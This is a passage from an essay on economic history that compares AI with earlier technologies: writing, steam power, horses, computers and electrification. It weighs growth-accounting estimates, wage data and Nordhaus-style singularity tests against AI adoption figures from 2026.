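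Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI with written language because it extends mental work, whereas a steam engine extends muscle. They describe three stages. Writing stored knowledge, printing spread it, and AI can now analyse it and produce more. They put this into a formula in which mental output depends on human ability *C*, available knowledge *K*, effort *E* and a constant *A*:

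*P* = *A* *C*<sup>*α*</sup>*K*<sup>*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*γ*</sup>

The exponents add up to 1 and determine how much each ingredient matters. Writing and printing multiply *K*. AI multiplies *C* by *η*<sub>*C*</sub> and *E* by *η*<sub>*E*</sub>. A revolution takes place if

*η*<sub>*C*</sub><sup>*α*</sup>*η*<sub>*E*</sub><sup>*γ*</sup> ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold for how much more productive an extra unit of human ability or effort must become.

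Fang and colleagues don't give values for the exponents, the multipliers or the threshold. If all three exponents are one third and AI doubles both ability and effort, productivity rises by 59 per cent. That counts as a revolution if the threshold *τ* is 1.5 but not if it is 2, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either number.

They do cite a test that could supply a multiplier for a single task. An AI system checked legal contracts in 26 seconds with 94 per cent accuracy, while lawyers took 92 minutes on average and were 85 per cent accurate. The system was about 212 times as fast. If we enter this as *η*<sub>*E*</sub> and leave ability unchanged, output rises about sixfold when *γ* is one third, but more than seventyfold when it is 0.8. Even with a precise measurement of the speedup, we would need to estimate *γ* and know how much of the economy consists of tasks like this one to determine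 the size of the effect.

The formula also leaves out the paper's most interesting claim, that AI goes beyond writing because it generates knowledge. In Fang and colleagues' equations, AI has no effect on *K*. Discoveries don't lead to further discoveries either, so the model describes a single rise in output and can't be used to predict whether growth would keep speeding up. A similar formula for physical work could include a steam engine as a multiplier on human effort. The mathematics therefore restates the analogy with language and gives no independent reason to prefer it to the analogy with steam.

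*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) uses the history of writing to argue against treating large models as minds. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, as writing and printing do. Large models do this by summarising an enormous body of human work and letting people rearrange it. A person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers.

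Farrell and colleagues also compare the models with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number that omits most of the detail but is still useful. Similarly, a large model is an incomplete but useful summary of its training data. They argue that more data and computing power will not turn such a summary into an intelligent agent, which would have to learn from a changing world and form new goals.

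Farrell and colleagues do not think this makes AI unimportant, since print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. People responded to them with editors, libel laws, peer review and financial regulators, and Farrell and colleagues expect AI to need similar institutions. In a passage quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell says this view pushes "Singularity thinking to one side". In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Shalizi later described AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution.

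One objection is that AI agents, unlike written records, can act on their own. An agent can take a goal, divide it into steps, carry them out and change its plan when one fails, while a book does nothing until somebody reads it. Socrates' complaint that a text always gives the same answer doesn't apply to an agent either. Farrell and colleagues could answer that they also compared AI with markets and bureaucracies, which produce decisions that no individual planned. But those decisions depend on people at almost every step. Clerks can refuse an order and traders can stop trading, whereas an AI agent may complete a long series of actions before anyone checks it.

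Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents with human capacities are possible in principle, but said in March 2025 that all existing AI systems were still very far from having them. Their argument therefore depends on a judgement about what AI can do, which can go out of date. Fang and colleagues describe a borderline case, in which MIT researchers used a machine-learning model to screen more than 100 million chemical compounds for possible antibiotics. It identified one, halicin, that cleared infections in mice. Nobody had recognised halicin as an antibiotic before, so the model did more than a library can. But people chose the question and tested the answer, so the model was still a tool for human research. Writing becomes a much weaker precedent once machines also choose the questions and test the answers.

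## Was the age of steam already a singularity?

Some writers think the singularity already happened, in the age of steam. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion" and gives it only a few paragraphs, but the argument is serious because he takes six things people expect of a future singularity and claims the nineteenth century had them all.

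### Shalizi's checklist

He begins with technology that grows exponentially but that nobody can forecast far ahead. Steam power fits this well. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and almost 9.7 million in 1907, so steam power doubled about every 13 years. Nobody in 1800 could have deduced the railway from that growth rate.

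Another criterion for a singularity is a disorienting transformation of human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. The nineteenth century surely brought one, but so did farming, and in Britain some of the change came before steam mattered much. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801 (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*).

Shalizi also lists the end of age-old limits of space and time, and the fusion of people with machines. Railways, steamships and telegraphs largely justify the first claim. The second is strained, because although factory hands had to keep pace with machines all day, people who predict such a fusion now usually mean something more physical, such as a device connected to the brain.

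Shalizi's last two criteria are the most original. People who fear a superhuman AI imagine a vast, inhuman system that processes information and keeps expanding. He says we already live among such systems, in the form of markets and bureaucracies. They calculate constantly without being intelligent in the way people are, and they draw ever more of the world into themselves. He calls this expansion a "drive" because "agenda" or "purpose" would make the systems sound too human. The nineteenth century extended their reach, but both are far older than steam, since officials in Uruk were already keeping accounts of grain 5,000 years ago.

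The checklist gives fair support to the idea that the nineteenth century was a singularity in Vinge's sense, a point beyond which people could not predict the future. It was not one in Good's sense, because no steam engine designed a better steam engine. Shalizi suspects that science fiction keeps putting the singularity in the future because we are living late in it and are still preoccupied with what happened. Even if the nineteenth century was a singularity, there could be another.

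### When did the break come?

DeLong agrees with Shalizi but focuses more on people's daily work. In a 2013 essay that Equitable Growth later republished, he observes that most people in history spent their time getting food, making cloth, digging, building and cleaning. In the richest cities today, few people do such work, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain one another or do research. These cities have enough food, clothing and shelter for everyone, so their people have left what DeLong calls the realm of necessity.

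DeLong divides the change into two stages. The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. Most people had still not caught up when he wrote, and only about 5 per cent lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. His singularity was therefore still going on almost a century after Shalizi's had ended.

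DeLong put the decisive break at 1870 more firmly in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress* (2022). He said that income and productivity began growing by 2 per cent a year only with the second industrial revolution, which included electrification, and that growth in the classic British industrial revolution was nowhere near that fast. He also gave rough growth rates for the world's technology, which he again calculated by adding half the population growth rate to the growth rate of income per person.

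| Period | Growth of world technology | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1500 | 5% per century | 1,400 years |
| 1500–1770 | 15% per century | 500 years |
| 1770–1870 | About 0.4% per year | 160 years |
| 1870–1913 | About 1.7% per year | 40 years |

(In the interview DeLong gave 70 years as the doubling time for 1770 to 1870, but that would require growth of 1 per cent a year.)

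Each of these rates is three or four times the one before it. The century of steam therefore brought nearly as big a proportional jump as the decades that followed, so the rates don't set 1870 apart. DeLong's better argument is that some gains can happen only once. A society can go only once from losing half its children before age five to losing very few, or from thinking about hunger for two hours a day to hardly thinking about it. In the richer countries, he says, this happened mostly in the fifty years after 1870. Growth since then has been about as fast but has mattered less, because people's needs are less urgent.

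Wages also support the later date. *The Hinge of Human History* (DeLong, 2023) cites estimates of what working-class wages could buy in a sample of cities. Workers in only one city, Leipzig, were substantially better off in 1870 than in 1730, and DeLong doubts that the Leipzig figures measure the same thing in both centuries.

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to measure the overall change by charting global conditions from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialization, and its peak since then is about 36 years higher than its earlier peak. World output per head stayed between $90 and $200 (in 1990 prices) until 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Nearly everyone had lived in extreme poverty, but that share fell sharply. Energy use per person and military power also rose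 steeply, at least in the leading regions of East and West. Muehlhauser included military power because a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly goods and people across it.

By these figures, less than a tenth of the rise in output per head between 1800 and 2000 had happened by 1900. Growth sped up during the nineteenth century, as Shalizi's account requires, but most of the rise came after the year he says the singularity ended.

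The early part of these charts is less certain than it looks. For life expectancy and poverty before industry, Muehlhauser drew smooth, slowly rising lines because he had no series of measurements. He found no long-run data on happiness or people's relationships. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the later gains, and warned that this was "quite plausibly wrong". The difference between then and now is so large that better data would hardly change it, but we can't infer from its size how much steam contributed.

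### How much of the growth came from steam?

Growth accounting divides output growth among its sources, such as one kind of machine. A technology's contribution is roughly its share of the economy's costs multiplied by its rate of improvement. If steam power makes up 2 per cent of a country's costs and becomes 5 per cent cheaper in a year, the country can produce the same output for 0.1 per cent less. A technology with a small share of costs can't add much to growth, however fast it improves.

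Crafts applied this method to Britain. Steam could raise output per worker as each worker got more steam power to use and as that power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the income from engines was about 2.2 per cent of national output. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.

Crafts estimated the gain from cheaper power using the cost of running one horsepower for a year in a Lancashire textile mill. This cost fell from £7.90 to £4.00 after adjusting for inflation. Britain was using 9.659 million horsepower by the end of the period, so it saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of output. Over 40 years, that adds another 0.05 percentage points a year, bringing the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 points. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

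| Percentage points added to yearly growth in British output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the decades that people usually call "the industrial revolution". In Allen's figures, British output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, so steam accounted for about a thirtieth of that growth. Steam contributed most about a century after James Watt's engine, when it added 0.41 percentage points to growth of roughly 1.1 per cent. Crafts concludes, correctly, that steam was never large enough to dominate British growth, but more than a third of a country's productivity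 growth is still a large contribution from one family of machines.

The historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800, including Watt's, with water or wind power would have cost only 0.2 per cent of national income (reported in Bottomley 2024, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*). The British economy was growing by about 1.7 per cent a year, so it would have made up that loss in about six weeks. Later research nearly doubled the estimated number of engines built in the eighteenth century, but even a loss twice as large would have delayed growth by only three months.

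### Why did the most famous machine do so little for so long?

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but it was an expensive way to drive machinery. Earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and his burned 12.5. That was a great improvement for mine owners, who had cheap coal and needed to pump out water. Mill owners beside a good river had little reason to switch. Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, and even then engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock.

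Higher pressure would have saved more coal, but it needed boilers that could withstand it. Engineers in Cornwall developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal there was very expensive. Lancashire's mill owners didn't copy them, since their coal was cheap and they needed reliable power. The cost of a horsepower in Manchester hardly changed between 1800 and the late 1830s. High pressure became worthwhile in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, and engineers developed it more actively after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked. By then an engine needed about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and by the early twentieth century it needed only 2.

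Steamships had a similar problem. A ship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early marine engines needed so much coal that ships had too little room for cargo. In 1870 steam was still uneconomic on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles. Better engines and lighter steel hulls made routes to the Far East viable by the 1890s. Railways spread faster, though the first major line did not open until 1830. By 1855 Britain had invested the equivalent of 30 per cent of its yearly output in them.

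Growth accounting could miss benefits that the owners of steam engines were not paid for, such as inventions that steam inspired in other industries. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850. Inventors had designed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown large with canals. After 1850, steadier engines and cheap shipping may have had important effects of this kind. Counting them would make steam's total contribution larger, but would place even more of it after 1850.

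Bottomley has two stronger objections. One is that estimates of steam's spread rely partly on official factory returns, which covered only textile mills until 1860. The fullest return, from 1870, still missed up to half of British manufacturing employment. In Suffolk, it recorded 630 silk workers, while a census a few months later counted 1,708. Bottomley compiled his own list of Suffolk's engines and found that steam was much more common than historians had thought. Similar undercounting elsewhere could mean that the mid-century estimates are considerably too low. The estimate for 1800 would change less because it comes from a separate count of engines, so steam's early spread would still look slow.

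He also objects that, even in a farming county, some work could not be done at a reasonable price without steam. Von Tunzelmann's calculation assumes that water or wind could always have replaced an engine. That may have been nearly true of the engines in use in 1800, but muscle, wind and water can supply only limited power, whereas coal let Britain keep adding more. Steam could therefore have done little to start industrial growth and still have been necessary to keep it going.

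### Who gained, and when?

In 1845, after decades of rising output, the German writer Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers. Allen named the period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Profits' share of national income roughly doubled, from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth.

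Allen thinks technology caused both the pause in wage growth and its end. New industries needed machines and buildings, their growing towns needed houses, and employers could seldom use extra labour instead. Capital was therefore scarce, and profits rose. Workers on average saved nothing, so investment came from landlords and capitalists, whose rising profits gave them more to invest. After several decades, the supply of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with output. Allen's mathematical model of this process reproduces the timing of the pause, although he fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain, all of which made food expensive.

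Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures. He finds that output per worker rose by about 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and he compares several estimates of the rise in real wages. The 12 per cent estimate is Charles Feinstein's, and Allen's own price index gives a slightly higher figure. Gregory Clark's estimate is much higher, as is that of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, whose *Unreal wages?* uses the pay of workers hired by the year. This avoids guessing how many days a year a day labourer worked, but people with such steady jobs may not have been typical.

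| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Average gain over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 4% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% | 6% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 11% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 14% |

If Clark is right, wages rose faster than output and there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's estimate or that of Humphries and Weisdorf, and Allen finds Clark's unconvincing. In Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), the average real wage is still flat from 1770 to 1840. Even by Clark's estimate, a worker's pay would buy only about 14 per cent more after 20 years, which is too slow for most people to call an explosion.

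Crafts disagrees with Allen mainly about whether employers took the workers' share. Suppose a weaver makes 20 yards of cloth a week and his wage buys 10 of them. A new machine lets him make 40 yards, and the price of cloth halves, but his wage and the price of bread stay the same. His wage now buys 20 yards, so he still gets half the value of what he makes, but he can buy no more bread than before. His employer hasn't gained either, because the benefit has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

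This is roughly what Crafts thinks happened. When he measures wages against the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share of income rises from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. In Allen's figures it falls to 44 per cent. Crafts agrees that the share of profits grew, but finds it grew at the expense of landlords. He concludes that economists who fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners need a different historical example. His argument weakens the case that owners gained at workers' expense, but workers' progress was still slow.

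Population growth is another explanation for the slow rise in wages. Crafts and Mills estimate that England's population could grow by only 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without pushing down real wages, and by 1.5 per cent afterwards. It grew by about 1.1 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. According to Crafts, that growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the older economy, but they rose by 12 per cent. Much of the early gain from industry therefore went to supporting more people, as in a Malthusian economy, but output grew fast enough for wages to rise slightly as well.

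Wages also don't reflect living conditions. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* puts life expectancy in Manchester in 1840 about 20 years below that in rural Surrey, so a mill worker could earn more than a farm labourer and still be worse off for moving to the city.

### Could workers go the way of horses?

Human workers eventually gained from engines, but working horses did not. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark describes how Britain needed more horses than ever in the nineteenth century even though railways took over long journeys, partly because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations. Steam engines were also too heavy for most fields and streets. The number of working horses peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901. The internal combustion engine was small enough to replace horses in fields and streets too, and by 1924 fewer than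 2 million were still working.

Clark attributes the collapse to the cost of feed. Suppose a horse costs £25 a year to feed and does work that a van can do for £20. Nobody will pay more than £20 for the horse's work, so its owner loses money by keeping it. Like Ben with his baskets, the horse can still find work, but not at a price that covers its food. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had after tractors arrived. Barnett's forecast that AI could push wages below subsistence follows the same reasoning.

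The history of horses is a good reason not to rely on a long record of machines raising the demand for labour. Engines created work for horses for 70 years after the first major railway opened, and anyone judging by that period would have expected this to continue. But the engines of that period could do only part of a horse's job.

The main reply is that people, unlike horses, can change occupation, own property and vote. Changing occupation has worked best so far. Horses had little to offer except muscle, whereas the descendants of farm labourers became teachers and nurses in the rich cities DeLong describes. But changing occupation will keep working only if machines leave people enough tasks that pay a living wage.

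In Allen's account, workers during Engels' pause on average had no savings, so they gained nothing directly from the high profits of the time.

Votes did little to end the pause, because most working men in Britain could not vote until long after wages had begun to rise. Votes mattered more later, when workers used them to obtain pensions and other support that did not depend on having a job. If machines replaced human labour, people, unlike the horses replaced by tractors, could demand a share of what the machines produced. They would have to get it through politics, because employers would no longer need their labour.

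## Why did computers take so long to raise output, and is AI following them?

Steam engines took most of a century to make much difference to British productivity. Computers improved far faster than steam engines, but they still took decades to raise productivity much. Of the six precedents, computers are the closest to AI, which runs on them, and economists have the best data on them.

### Cheap computing and slow growth

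*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 devices with a person doing sums by hand. A clerk with an adding machine in 1909 was about six times as fast as one without. Until the Second World War, computing improved by around 3 per cent a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. Improvement sped up in about 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the price of a computation fell by about 31 per cent a year, and after 1980 it fell by almost half every year. After adjusting for inflation, a calculation that would have cost $7 trillion in 1850 cost about $1 in 2006.

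American productivity growth slowed while computers were spreading through offices. Output per hour worked grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973, but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1973 to 1990. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

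The paradox seemed to be over for only a few years. Productivity growth rose to 2 per cent in 1997 and 1998, and in 2000 Solow said that computers had finally appeared in the statistics. But Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to Australian economists, reported that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent.

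Slower progress in computing can't explain why productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

A simpler explanation is that computers, like early steam engines, were too small a part of the economy to add much to its growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) includes this in its review of the usual answers, since computers made up only a small share of output and of the capital stock. In American data that Nordhaus later compiled, computers and their accessories were 0.7 per cent of private capital in 1990. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't explain why firms weren't spending more on computers when they were becoming so cheap.

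### Factories had to change first

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the slow gains from computers by comparing them with the electrification of factories. The dynamo in the title is a machine that generates electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

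The reason was the layout of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned long shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Because power had to travel mechanically, owners stacked their workshops on several floors around the engine. All the belts ran at the same speed, and managers placed machines near the shafts rather than where they best suited the work.

At first, owners who switched to electricity simply put a large motor where the engine had been. This produced almost no measurable gain, according to the writer Antoine Buteau's summary of David's argument. The gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Factories then no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. American manufacturing productivity surged only after the First World War, some forty years after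 the first generating stations, because owners with sound old buildings had little reason to abandon them sooner.

Computers posed a similar problem for offices. If a wholesaler's clerks type orders into a computer, print them out and send the paper to the warehouse as before, the firm saves only some handwriting. It saves far more if customers enter their own orders and the warehouse works directly from the same records, but then it has to change several people's jobs and persuade its customers to cooperate.

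David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and the dynamo would have many limitations if taken very literally. By 1990 computers had spread faster than the dynamo had at a comparable stage, but David cited estimates that only 10 per cent of the world's 50 million businesses used computers and that only 2 per cent of business information was in digital form.

His explanation fits both technologies, but it is hard to refute. If a technology has not yet raised productivity, a believer can always say that firms have not finished reorganising. To test the idea, we need a way to measure the reorganisation itself.

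In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), the paper behind Syverson's talk, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to do this. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and one year ten of them stop to redesign jobs around new software and train their colleagues. Statisticians see 90 units and conclude that productivity has fallen by 10 per cent, because they don't count the redesign and training as a valuable investment. Some years later, the same 100 workers make 115 units. Statisticians now credit the whole increase to higher productivity, although part of it is the return on the uncounted investment. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

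When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted this hidden investment in American data, productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Most of the continuing effect came from software. The widening gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. The slowdown after 2004 remains, however, because official figures had also understated growth before then, which is how the 11.3 per cent gap opened. The J-curve is a good reason to expect a delay, but it can't be used to predict how large the eventual gain will be.

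### How would we know if a singularity were coming?

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to cause an economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years. He then worked out what the economy should look like as it approached a singularity.

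How much cheaper computing raises growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose computing halves in price compared with labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so they spend 19 per cent more on it relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and spend 29 per cent less. If the elasticity stays above one, the fast-improving input makes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth rises towards that input's own rate. If it stays below one, spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce, and further progress in computing eventually adds little to growth. Software can't replace food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

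A takeover can begin with consumers or with producers. Among producers it can lead to accelerating growth, because capital is itself something the economy makes. Once labour hardly matters, the growth rate of output is

*g* = *h* + *s*(*Y*/*K*)

where *h* is the yearly improvement in capital, *s* the share of output that people invest, and *Y*/*K* the output from each unit of capital. Suppose capital improves by 10 per cent a year, people invest 20 per cent of output, and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Growth is then 10 + 10 = 20 per cent. But capital keeps improving, so output per unit of capital doubles in about seven years, which raises growth to 30 per cent. After another seven years it reaches 50 per cent. This is faster than exponential growth, although unlike hyperbolic growth it never becomes infinite on a particular date.

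In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a fixed number of workers, growth took about 70 years to exceed the chart's range. Wages also soared, because total income grew enormously even as workers' share of it shrank. This result is more optimistic than Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence, but it depends on workers remaining imperfect substitutes for machines. Nordhaus noted that if computers could fully replace one group of workers, that group's wages would fall along with the price of computers.

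He derived seven tests from this theory and applied them to American data up to about 2014. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, follows some of the same measures and adds others.

| Measure | What an approaching singularity requires | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods that are rapidly becoming cheaper | Shifted slightly away: failed | Not included |
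| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slight decline: failed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising since 2000: passed | Still rising |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell more slowly after 2000: failed | Not included |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises very fast | Fell slowly: failed | Dropped as ambiguous |
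| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising overall: passed | Still rising |
| Wages | Grow faster | Grew more slowly after 2000: failed | Not included |

The two tests that passed put the singularity far in the future. In the simulation, growth reaches 20 per cent a year once capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share had been rising by just under half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. The test based on information technology's share of capital gave a date more than a century away. Software's share of private capital was growing but was only 1.6 per cent in 2012, and computers' share had fallen since 1990.

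In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that the data had contradicted four of the model's six predictions about production. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Nordhaus reached much the same conclusion in an updated version published in 2021, and estimated that growth of 20 per cent a year was at least a century away.

Some people in the technology industry replied that official statistics miss the gains. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that nobody had a good way of measuring what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus answered that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, and that if it makes an airline more efficient, the gain appears in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of national output. He calculated that even if statisticians understated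 productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper limit, they would understate overall growth by only 0.025 points. He seems to have misplaced the decimal point, because 2.5 per cent of 10 points is 0.25 points. That would be enough to turn the slight slowdown he found into a slight acceleration, but it is still tiny beside growth of 20 per cent.

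A more serious objection to Nordhaus's dates is that he extended past trends in a straight line, whereas growth in his own model accelerates. The dates could therefore be too late even if the technology stays the same. His data also describe computers that could not do most people's jobs, and that may change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI allows capital to substitute for labour. Such AI would raise the elasticity that Nordhaus was trying to infer from the past. His tests are therefore better at detecting a singularity that has already begun than at ruling out a later one.

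The Stanford researchers use twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. They classify two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Overall, they see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". They left out capital per unit of output because growth driven by self-reproducing machines might lower the ratio, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise.

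Even the two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of business assets that consists of software and research, may not have much to do with AI. The researchers compare each indicator with its range around the 2010 level, so a measure that has kept rising since before modern AI can count as strong evidence. They describe both of these as continuing their historical upward trend. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it reaches the top fifth of the range expected without a transformation, which two or three out of twelve should do by chance. Six did, but several of them overlap. Broadly, the two signs that Nordhaus found in 2015 were still present in 2026, and productivity had still not accelerated.

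### Where AI stood in 2026

AI has reached firms quickly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI in less than five years. David's figure of 10 per cent for computers dates from about four decades after the first commercial machines, but it covers the whole world and so is not directly comparable with the American figures. AI also had an easier start because firms already owned the computers and internet connections it needs.

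Profits have lagged behind adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The J-curve predicts this pattern in the early years of a useful technology, but a technology that wasn't very useful would produce it too, so we can't tell from the survey which is true.

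AI's effect on output is easier to measure in software, because researchers can count both the work and the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

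A large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller one in the whole job. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and the rest spent deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77, so the team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 56 per cent more unless the other 64 hours also changed. Like the factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts, the team has improved only one part of the process. The hours in this example are invented to match the two reported figures, and the extra code may also be less useful.

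The most hopeful evidence comes from the American economy as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and co-wrote the J-curve paper, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. Revised figures showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs that year, down from an earlier estimate of 584,000, while output kept growing at a healthy rate. Brynjolfsson thought the country was moving from investing in AI into a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve.

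That may be right, but one year is weak evidence. Output per worker can also rise when employers stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, and by July his own lab's tracker still showed no shift in productivity growth.

Official figures may also be missing some output. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Isabel Juniewicz and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, August 2026) estimates that these figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of what the chip designer Nvidia earns from its work in the United States, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. However, this income comes from selling equipment for AI, and it would be large during an investment boom even if the buyers never found a profitable use for the chips.

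### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better AI methods affect the economy only after someone has built useful products from them and people have changed how they work. Methods can improve within months, but organisations take longer because they have to change jobs, rules and habits. Hospitals, for example, must also make sure that a new system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They also warn that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many users spend little time with AI.

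The figures for 2026 fit this view well, but they also fit the early stages of something faster. The gains from earlier technologies had to wait until people reorganised work around them, as they did when they redesigned factories for the dynamo. An AI agent may be able to do part of that reorganisation itself, by rewriting a firm's software, drafting new procedures and teaching them to the staff. New capabilities also reach existing customers as soon as a developer updates its model, with no need for new buildings.

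This is the best reason to think that the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI, but it has limits. A shortage of good plans is only one cause of delay. Managers may not trust an agent with the accounts, insurers may refuse to cover its mistakes, and employees may resist changes that would eliminate their jobs. Even if an AI writes an excellent plan for reorganising a hospital, the hospital still has to adopt it. Competition could reduce some of these delays, because new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new factories could be built without shafts, and take customers from older firms. This would take longer in regulated or capital-intensive industries.

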